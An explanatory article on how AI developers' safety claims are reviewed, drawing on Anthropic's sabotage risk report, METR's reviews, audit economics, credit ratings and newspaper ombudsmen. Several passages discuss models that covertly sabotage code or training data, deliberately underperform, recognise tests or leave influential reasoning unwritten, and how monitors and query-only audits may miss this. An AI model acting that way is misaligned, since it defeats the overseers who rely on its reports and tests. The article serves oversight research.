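# External and internal review of AI developers' safety claims

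## Safety claims and the people who check them

A safety claim is a public statement by a developer of advanced AI that a system, or the developer's own use of it, carries an acceptable level of risk. Customers, insurers and governments have to decide how far to believe such claims, usually without the full evidence, because much of what a developer knows about training and testing stays inside the company. Someone else could check the claims on their behalf: a team employed by the company, a council of advisers, an outside organisation that the company gives access, or a critic who has only the published documents. Newspapers and the chemical, nuclear and aviation industries tried versions of these arrangements long before AI companies did.

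### One claim and its evidence

In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on "sabotage risk", its term for the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) judged the risk "very low but not negligible". It gave no numerical estimate because it did not think it understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on one.

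The safety case relied heavily on three narrower claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then examined nine ways a disaster could happen, including through hidden flaws planted in code and corrupted training data for later models. Bowman (2025), the lead author of the safety case, reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

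The public saw only part of that information. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, saw more of it as an outside reviewer and agreed that the risk was very low. The table draws on Anthropic's text and on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which lists public and nonpublic evidence separately.

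| Supporting claim | Evidence anyone can read | Evidence that Anthropic showed only to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks | Test results from the model's release; METR's own estimates of how long a task the model can complete | Further documents on why the model fell short of a danger threshold for autonomy; estimates of the growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between models |
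| Opus 4 cannot reliably hide what it is doing | Results of three tests of covert sabotage | Details of how training may have discouraged the model from revealing harmful reasoning |
| Opus 4 has no stable dangerous goals | Findings of a pre-release audit of the model's behaviour | Unredacted samples of the audit data; evidence on the accuracy of Anthropic's automated monitors |

An outsider can partly test the first claim by giving the model a long task. The second depends on the model's training history, which nobody could have determined by questioning Opus 4. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It blamed the error on internal miscommunication.

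Later reports contained larger surprises. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also revealed an internal model that it had no plans to release, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Public evidence still matters to a reviewer who has seen more than the public has. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

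### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The card for Opus 4 included results on autonomy and cybersecurity and the findings of the behavioural audit. Developers differ in what they report. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or withheld the results.

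A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) preferred this term to "safety case" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because a safety case might imply that the developer has reduced risk to a level set in advance. They meant only to describe the risk as they found it. A reviewer therefore has to judge separately whether the description is accurate and whether the risk is acceptable.

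The standard for acceptability, where one exists, usually comes from a safety framework, a company's own published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force in 2025 required a full argument about misalignment only for future models that passed a certain capability threshold. Opus 4 had not passed it, so the 2025 report was a practice run. Version 3.0 of the policy provides for risk reports every three to six months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company can change the policy's contents at any time, and read it as a plan rather than a set of commitments. A reviewer's confirmation that a company followed its framework is therefore a fairly limited finding.

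### Four kinds of reviewer

Internal review is done by the company's employees or by people its governing bodies appoint. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team did this for the 2025 report, reading the unredacted text and publishing its own review.

An advisory council is a group of outsiders a company appoints to advise it, usually without the power to make decisions. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, whose members included two former senators and a former deputy director of the CIA. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* described the council's task as advising on how to keep the United States and its allies ahead in technology. That description does not include checking safety claims, so a reader who sees distinguished names on such a council should first look at what it was set up to do.

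An invited reviewer is an outside body that examines a company on terms both have agreed to, as METR did in 2025. Members of the reviewer's staff who work inside the company for a period are embedded evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic admitted six METR researchers as embedded evaluators and gave them company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

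Uninvited critics judge a company from public or leaked evidence. For example, Mowshowitz (thezvi) commented on the Opus 4.6 system card in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He observed that Anthropic was confident that a drop in the model's score on a sabotage test was real, but that the card did not explain why. His point was fair, but he could not make anyone respond to it.

### Five properties of a useful check

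How much a favourable review should reassure anyone depends on its false pass rate, the probability that the reviewer approves a false claim. Nobody can determine that rate from a single review, but readers can examine how the review was set up. Five properties of that setup matter most.

A reviewer's findings are limited by the evidence it can access. Independence concerns who appoints and pays the reviewer. Under a company-pays model, the company being reviewed does both, and researchers have measured how this affects judgement in other industries. A reviewer can also depend on a company that doesn't pay it. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free usage, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported.

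Competence means being able to interpret the evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors with deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and expect that some organisations will have to subcontract to cover all four. Former senators may be excellent judges of defence policy but be unable to tell whether a sabotage test was any good.

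A reviewer's freedom to publish determines whether anyone else learns what the reviewer found. Companies usually limit this freedom through a redaction right, which lets them have material removed from a review before publication. In 2025 METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic inspect METR's review before it was published. METR reported that Anthropic altered nothing and that the process had not led METR to change its conclusions or tone.

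The last property is power to change a decision. METR had no formal power of this kind in 2025, because customers were already using Opus 4 when the review began. Its questions did speed up some changes in how Anthropic trains models, and such influence can be valuable. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government AI institutes that found problems which developers then fixed before release, though developers are free to decline such advice.

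### Why the properties conflict

Most of the conflicts arise because the company owns the evidence. Employees see a great deal of it but have a stake in the outcome, while outsiders, who may have no stake, often lack the access they would need to assess the risk. The company can refuse an outsider's request for more access, attach conditions or decline to renew the arrangement for the next model. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, and those with more typically worked under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A reviewer who hopes to get access again has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody there raises the matter.

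Developers also have reasons to limit access, since deeper access could leak trade secrets and the models themselves. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call this assertion unsubstantiated in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

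Reviewers who are given access may also lose some freedom to publish. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had studied about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them because he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. An uninvited critic would have faced no redactions but would not have seen the test scores of unreleased models.

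Better terms can ease this conflict. UA.News reported that Anthropic is building a three-tier system for outside evaluators, in which those with more access also have more freedom to publish. Evaluators in the bottom tier need the company's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and need no approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier so far, has access close to an employee's. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR from publishing, but can still redact narrow categories of information such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic still decides whom to admit, though. That probably makes it harder for evaluators to gain power over decisions, since a company has less reason to invite someone who could stop a release than someone who can only comment on it.

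### Levels of access

The least access a company can offer is black-box access, which lets a reviewer put questions to a finished model and read its answers. A reviewer can use it to prove that a dangerous ability exists, because one clear demonstration is enough. It is harder to prove that an ability is absent. Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions, since there are too many possible inputs to cover. The reviewer's choice of questions also biases the result, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. If a filter screens the model's inputs or outputs, the reviewer cannot study the model and the filter separately.

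*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favorable to querying. It argues that querying shows how the actual system behaves, works whatever the model's internal design, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper treats querying as the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with the view that a rigorous audit needs more.

The next level is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. A reviewer who sees it in raw form can look for signs that the model has recognised a test or is deliberately underperforming. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to carry out a harmful side task without being caught. With its reasoning switched on, Opus 4 was easy to catch because it could not avoid mentioning the side task in its reasoning. But Anthropic also found that Opus 4's reasoning often left out information that had influenced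 its behaviour, and METR thought a model might learn to pursue bad goals without writing anything about them. Innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety unless the reviewer also knows how the developer trained the model.

Reviewers who can inspect a model's weights, the numerical values it acquires in training, can use methods that querying does not allow. They can compute which inputs are most likely to make the model fail instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability returns, an important check because a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a language model's safety training. Access to the weights also helps reviewers show that a model lacks a particular flaw. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. A reviewer limited to queries can only collect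 examples of even-handed answers. A reviewer with access to the internals might find that the model's internal state contains no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal, which would be considerably stronger evidence that it will not treat the two groups differently.

Reviewers can use training data to trace where a problem came from. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

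These methods are less mature than readers might assume from the argument for them. In its 2025 assessment of Opus 4, Anthropic made no significant use of tools that examine a model's internals, even though it had complete access to the model. A company can partly address the security objection by letting reviewers run their analyses remotely without copying the weights, or by hosting the reviewers in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear operators receive international inspectors.

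Access to company records and staff comes last in this order, but a reviewer can have it without having the weights. METR's list of what it received in 2025 includes internal documents, written answers and interviews, but no weights. This access lets a reviewer establish whether the company ran the tests it describes, what it learned from them and who made which decisions. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody knew of a reason the model's reasoning text would be misleading. It then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed one and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute.

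Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, count that review among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At that level, auditors may catch honest errors but largely take the company's statements at face value. They would want tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and several audit teams with no shared dependencies to rule out deliberate deception. They judged in January 2026 that this level of scrutiny was not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

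## How pay and selection affect a reviewer's honesty

Even a reviewer with full access may not report its findings accurately. Economists have studied how pay, selection and control over publication affect the accuracy of reviewers' reports, using simple models and a large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### What a favourable review is worth

Suppose that before any review an outsider gives a safety claim a probability p of being true. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the reviewer passes every true claim and passes false claims at a rate b, the false pass rate. After a pass, the outsider should believe the claim with probability

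p / (p + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.7, a thousand such claims would include 700 true ones and 300 false ones. If a reviewer passes everything (b = 1), the outsider's belief that a passed claim is true stays at 0.70. If the reviewer passes all the true claims and half of the false ones (b = 0.5), 700 of the 850 passed claims are true, so that belief rises to 0.82. At b = 0.1, only 30 false claims pass and it rises to 0.96.

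People who start from different beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same review. Someone who gave the claim a probability of 0.3 would reach only 0.81 after a pass from the reviewer with b = 0.1. Real reviewers also reject some true claims, so the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how many times more often they pass true claims than false ones. A pass from a reviewer who approves 90% of true claims and 45% of false ones is as strong evidence as a pass from one who approves all true claims and 50% of false ones.

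A company that picks its reviewers can weaken the evidence a pass provides without corrupting anyone. It can do this by shopping, which means commissioning several reviews and publishing the one it likes. Suppose three independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of passing a false claim (b = 0.1). The chance that all three reject it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so a false claim gets at least one pass about 27% of the time. A reader who sees a pass and knows how the company got it should believe the claim with probability 0.90, while a reader who thinks there was only one review will believe it with probability 0.96. With ten reviewers, a false claim gets at least one pass 65% of the time, and the informed reader's probability drops to 0.78.

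If the company had been required to publish all three reviews and all had been favourable, the false pass rate would have been one in a thousand and belief would have exceeded 0.999. The same three reviewers can therefore provide strong or fairly weak evidence, depending on who controls publication.

These figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers who rely on the same company documents tend to make the same mistakes, so a company gains less by shopping for a favorable reviewer, but agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic's mistaken first statement to METR about training pressure would have misled any other reviewer who took it at face value.

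### When reputation is enough

So far b has been a fixed number. In practice a reviewer can choose to be more lenient, and a client who can hire someone else gives it a reason to. The usual reply is that a reviewer lives by its reputation. That holds for a self-interested reviewer if

chance of exposure × value of the lost reputation > business gained by pleasing the client

If a lenient review would bring in $2 million and the chance of exposure is 5%, the reviewer's reputation must be worth more than $40 million for the expected loss to exceed the gain. At a 1% chance, it must be worth more than $200 million. A reviewing organisation whose expected future profits are below the relevant figure has more to gain from leniency than to lose. The gain may be future access rather than a fee.

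*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by their risk of default. An agency receives an imperfect private signal about whether an investment is good or bad and decides what to report. Investors can catch a false report only if the investment defaults, so the chance of exposure is the chance that the signal was right multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. If signals are right 80% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time, an agency that knowingly inflates a rating gets caught 16% of the time. When the fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation, the agency gives every investment a good rating.

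A reviewer's mistakes may be less likely to be exposed with AI safety claims than with bonds. A developer could understate the risk of a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred and still see no catastrophe for years, so a reviewer who approved the claim would face little risk of embarrassment. Users can more easily disprove claims about ordinary behaviour, such as whether a model will help someone break into a computer network.

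*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models how the risk of losing its reputation can keep a certifier honest. The certifier charges a fee to inspect products and announce their quality. It can instead sell a top rating for a bribe, which also saves it the cost of the inspection. Buyers always learn a product's true quality by using it, and they never again trust a certifier that lied. The certifier stays honest if its future profits from honest work exceed the largest bribe it could get.

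By Strausz's formula, the largest bribe is worth six times the certifier's honest profit in a single period if inspections cost nothing, the certifier gets the full value of any bribe, and it charges the fee that maximises its honest profit. The certifier then stays honest only if it values a dollar of profit next period at 86 cents or more today. If two certifiers split the customers evenly, the threshold rises to 92 cents because each has half as much future business to lose. Strausz concludes that honest certification is easier to sustain with a single certifier and high prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise charge.

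The model also explains why outside certifiers might exist. A certifier that lies for one client collects one bribe but risks the business of all its other clients, while a producer vouching for its own goods risks only its own future sales. By the same reasoning, concern for reputation does less to keep a reviewer of advanced AI honest than it does for a testing laboratory with thousands of customers, because only a few companies develop the most capable models and any one of them may provide a large share of the reviewer's work.

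Reforms that target only one side of the condition can fall short of their aim. After Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's false accounts, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which separated auditing from consulting so that clients could no longer reward a friendly auditor with consulting contracts. Strausz pointed out that the separation also reduces the future income an auditor would lose by being caught, and could therefore make capture more likely. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the consulting income a client could use as a reward.

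Other economists have proposed changing what a certificate contains or who is liable for a false one. In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner argue that less precise certificates can reduce the threat of capture by limiting feasible bribes, although they also give the public less information. In *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston find in their model that holding an organisation liable for its misstatements strongly deters them and increases trust. Greater liability for the certifier can reduce trust when organisations have to obtain certification whatever it costs. Applying the first finding to AI would mean holding the developer liable for a false safety claim even if a reviewer had approved it.

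The same condition applies to an employee who reviews their own company's claims. The gain from approving a claim is then a promotion, a share award or keeping the job. Suppose that gain is worth $500,000 and the chance that anyone outside will trace a bad approval to the employee is 2%. The employee's outside reputation would have to be worth more than $25 million for the risk of losing it to outweigh the gain, and most people earn less than that in a lifetime. The chance of being traced is often low because the company publishes the claim under its own name.

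A company can reduce what an employee who reviews a model stands to gain from dishonesty, for instance by not letting the people who want to release the model decide the reviewer's pay and promotion. Many people will tell the truth even when it hurts them, but outsiders can more easily ask how the company sets a reviewer's pay than observe the reviewer's character.

### Why silence should count against a company

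A company that controls publication can also publish nothing, and readers should sometimes treat that as bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who can hide facts about his product but cannot lie about them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell that he is withholding something, the buyer should assume the hidden facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

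To see why, imagine that reviewers have given four companies safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 20 out of 100, and that customers know each company has a score. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 57.5, for each, so the companies with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. Once they do, customers assume an average of 35 for the other two, so the company with 50 publishes as well. Customers can then infer the last company's score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year as Milgrom.

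Unravelling requires customers to know that a score exists. In the earlier example, with p = 0.7 for the claim and b = 0.1 for the reviewer, true claims always pass. If the company publishes only passes and customers know that a review took place, they can infer from silence that the claim failed, and their belief in it falls to zero. If they think there was an even chance of a review, whether or not the claim was true, their belief falls only to 0.55. If they think the chance was one in ten, it falls to 0.68, barely below the original 0.7. A company that commissions reviews privately can therefore withhold a bad one with almost no loss of belief in its claim.

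Inconclusive tests also help sellers hide bad results. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose test sometimes produces no clear result announces good results and stays silent about bad ones. Buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one, so they slightly overvalue a poor product. We cannot count on certifiers to remove this ambiguity. *Certification Design with Common Values* finds that the certifier's preferred design leaves some sellers uninformed about their products, so the market receives only partial disclosure.

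DeepSeek's silence about safety tests in its v3.2 system card was ambiguous in the same way. A developer can make its silence informative by announcing each review before it begins, naming the reviewer and the date the findings are due. If no findings appear by then, readers have a reason to ask why. Similarly, readers can draw an inference from a redaction only if they know that the company removed something.

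### The Gujarat experiment

Theoretical models can show how an arrangement might distort a review, but not by how much in practice. The best measurement of that distortion comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

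The court had included several safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably reporting readings they had not taken.

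Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of a sample of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, while the rest stayed under the existing rules.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits, called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received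 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked plants in both groups. The table gives the results. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Measure | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
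| Back-check readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the standard for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining cluster of readings just under the limit shows that some continued.

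These results give a rough idea of how large b can be under a company-pays model. In the old system, about 44% of back-check readings exceeded the limit, and auditors falsely passed about 29% of all readings. Assuming they passed every reading that truly complied, their false pass rate was about 0.65 under the old rules and about 0.14 under the new ones. The probability that a reading reported as a pass truly complied would have been about 0.66 under the old rules and about 0.92 under the new ones.

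The same audit firms reported differently under the new rules, which is evidence against the idea that the rules simply attracted more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

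About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

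The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator focused on the worst violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants had a reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator was likely to act on the worst results. A safety review that no customer or regulator acts on would give a developer much less reason to change anything.

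The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Accuracy pay began a year later, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had fallen during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started. But every auditor working under the new rules started on accuracy pay at the same time, so this comparison was not randomised.

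The parts also probably depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would keep favoring lenient ones even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings or accept side payments from the plant. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund might be sensible, but supporters couldn't credit that measure alone with the 80% reduction.

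A back-check also requires a measurement that a second person can repeat. Another team can rerun a test of whether a model writes malicious code and compare the results, but no one can check an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe this way. Duflo and colleagues add that auditors in complex settings may need assignments longer than a year, because learning a client's business takes time. This probably applies to auditors of AI developers too. The study's results cover only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

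### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies show how the company-pays model worked in a much richer industry with famous names to protect. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into complicated securities and paid the agencies to rate them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that an agency typically got its fee only if it issued the rating. A bank that disliked a proposed rating could try another agency. Brian Clarkson, then president of the agency Moody's, admitted that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" (quoted by Bolton and colleagues).

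The rating agencies had a lot of business to lose. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In a sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, the SEC found that 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. An agency that upset one of these arrangers could lose many future deals. In April 2007 an analyst at one of the agencies wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Starting that year, the agencies downgraded large numbers of these securities.

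The agencies' executives often argued that they had to protect their reputation for accurate and timely ratings. A reputation takes years to build, and investors would have no use for an agency they didn't trust. The argument is reasonable, but under the reputation condition it holds only if investors are fairly likely to discover inflated ratings and can then take their business elsewhere.

Neither requirement was sure to be met. During a housing boom few securities default, so an inflated rating can go unnoticed for years. Investors also had few alternatives. In 1975 the SEC had created an official category of recognised agencies, and other regulators came to rely on it. Mergers reduced the original seven agencies to three, and the SEC admitted no newcomers until 2003. A recognised agency with a damaged reputation could still sell to customers who needed a recognised agency's rating.

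The agencies could also argue that their mistakes were honest. Deven Sharma, the president of Standard & Poor's, told Congress in October 2008 that the company's historical data and assumptions had significantly underestimated how bad things would get. That could account for many bad ratings, because a flawed model used by well-meaning analysts would produce errors in the same direction across a whole market.

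Honest error less easily explains ratings that varied with the agency's interests. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by He, Qian and Strahan which found that agencies rated large issuers of these securities more favourably. Griffin and Tang found that when an agency adjusted its own model's output, it tended to raise the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. None of these studies assigned agencies to clients at random, so other differences between large and small clients could explain part of the pattern. Together, though, the findings are hard to explain by honest error alone.

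Duflo and colleagues also describe a study by Griffin and Tang that compared two teams inside a single rating agency. The surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, judged a class of complex debt securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company, so in internal review, an employee's duties and incentives may matter as much as being an employee.

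Competition among rating agencies did not solve the problem. Two ratings could in principle give investors more information than one, but in the model by Bolton and colleagues, two agencies can serve investors worse because the issuer can buy only the more flattering rating. They note that Becker and Milbourn found that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor. Similarly, a larger market of AI evaluators may not be more honest if developers remain free to choose among them and to publish what they like.

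In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. According to Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating but still lets the issuer shop for a favorable one, so they would also require the publication of every rating that an issuer requests. An agency that gets paid regardless also has less reason to spend money on getting the rating right, so they want someone to oversee the agencies' methods.

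## News ombudsmen and public editors

A news ombudsman investigates complaints about the organisation that employs them and often criticises it in its own pages. American newspapers have appointed ombudsmen since 1967, and some call them public editors. The newspaper chooses and pays the ombudsman, so this is a company-pays model like the one in Gujarat. A few newspapers still chose whom to hire but tried to keep the ombudsman honest through the terms of the contract.

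### The terms of the job

The Washington Post arrived at its terms for ombudsmen by trial and error. Zagoria (1986), in *Press Ombudsmen*, recalls that the paper's first three ombudsmen were senior editors on temporary assignment, who criticised their colleagues and then returned to work alongside them. The Post switched to outsiders with a background in journalism, on contracts that eventually ran for two years and could not be renewed. Zagoria, who had held the job, thought this discouraged ombudsmen from going easy on management to win another term. In terms of the reputation condition, the contract removed most of what a reviewer could gain by being lenient.

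Daniel Okrent, the first public editor of the New York Times, insisted that only a copy editor he had approved could see his column before it was printed, by his account in *The Public Editor's Club at The New York Times* (Robinson, 2017), an oral history by all six holders of the post. METR had less freedom in 2025, when Anthropic could inspect its review before publication. Clark Hoyt, the third public editor, had a contract that let the Times dismiss him only for doing no work or breaking the paper's written ethics guidelines.

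Public editors also had an office in the building and could question reporters, editors and the publisher. Before each column ran, Hoyt chose to show it to the people he had written about. They caught a couple of errors and he sometimes changed his wording, but he says they never led him to change a basic judgement.

Ombudsmen usually lack authority over the newsroom. They can recommend a correction or criticise an editor for refusing one, but the editor decides what to print. The scholar Christopher Meyers has argued for giving ombudsmen real powers to intervene. Fidalgo (2002), a former ombudsman at the Portuguese daily *Público*, disagrees in *The ombudsman's role in the eyes of the newsroom*. He thinks such powers would clash with the editor's responsibilities and make journalists more defensive. He considers public recommendations a fairly strong tool, because readers can check later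 whether the newspaper followed them.

### What happens to a complaint

In the mid-1980s the Post's ombudsman received 100 to 150 complaints a week, and fewer than half of them needed further work. One concerned a front-page story that opened by describing a woman smuggling cocaine into Miami inside the body of a dead infant. On the day it appeared, a television reporter in Miami protested that he had checked numerous sources and found no support for it.

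Zagoria asked the Post's reporter where the story came from. She had heard it from a colleague, who had heard it years earlier from a customs agent. After many phone calls, Zagoria found that the smuggler was a hypothetical example from a training programme for customs agents. He then got the paper to print a correction withdrawing the story.

The television reporter had good reason for doubt, but he could not have traced the story through the Post's own staff. Zagoria could, because reporters had to deal with him, though he still needed the editors to agree to the correction.

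Other complaints ended without agreement. In 2011 Arthur Brisbane, the fourth public editor of the Times, examined an article on the economics of shale gas. He concluded that it relied on people in active disputes with those they criticised and did not disclose this. He spent hours with the reporter, Ian Urbina, and two editors, who conceded nothing. The editors replied in print that his column got many facts wrong, and Urbina says Brisbane had made up his mind before they met. Readers could compare the two accounts, but no one had the authority to decide between them.

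A public editor with a secure contract could still feel pressure to be lenient. Barney Calame, the second public editor, reviewed an article by Kurt Eichenwald about a teenager who had performed in webcam pornography. Calame worried about spoiling the article's chances of winning a Pulitzer Prize. The executive editor, Bill Keller, was also criticising him by email and in the press. Calame admits that he was a little lenient in his first column. After it emerged that Eichenwald had paid the young man $2,000, Calame wrote a second column covering the controversy in detail.

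### Louisville, Washington and New York

In 1967 A. H. Raskin, an editor at the New York Times, proposed that every newspaper set up a "Department of Internal Criticism". Norman Isaacs, editor of the Courier-Journal in Louisville, Kentucky, read his article and started looking for an ombudsman the next day. *What do ombudsmen do?* (Tate, 1984) reports that the Louisville ombudsmen answered complaints but did not write columns. The Washington Post, which created the position in 1970, was the first newspaper whose ombudsman also criticised it publicly every week. By 1984, 21 of the 29 American ombudsmen wrote regular columns, while the others relied on memos, newsletters and phone calls.

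The Post's arrangement had its best-known test in 1981, after Post reporter Janet Cooke won a Pulitzer Prize for a story about an eight-year-old heroin addict she had invented. The ombudsman, Bill Green, published a 14,000-word account of what went wrong, which NewsWatch's *The lowly newspaper ombudsman is now poised to be a star* (2006) calls the most famous ombudsman column in history. Green's account is good evidence that an ombudsman could publish damaging findings about his employer, but he wrote it after the story had won the prize, so it doesn't show that ombudsmen catch fabrications early.

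Newspapers often created the post of ombudsman when they were in trouble. In late 1987 readers in Amarillo, Texas, organised a boycott of the local paper's subscriptions and advertising, and members and supporters of a group campaigning for a better newspaper filled 1,500 seats at the civic centre. The editors soon hired an ombudsman to answer complaints and write a twice-weekly column, according to McKenna's *The loneliest job in the newsroom*.

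The New York Times resisted appointing a public editor until 2003, when it discovered that its reporter Jayson Blair had made up details in several articles, some of them on the front page. Its two top editors resigned. On his first day in charge, their successor, Keller, accepted an internal recommendation to create the post. All six people who held it over the next 14 years came from outside the paper.

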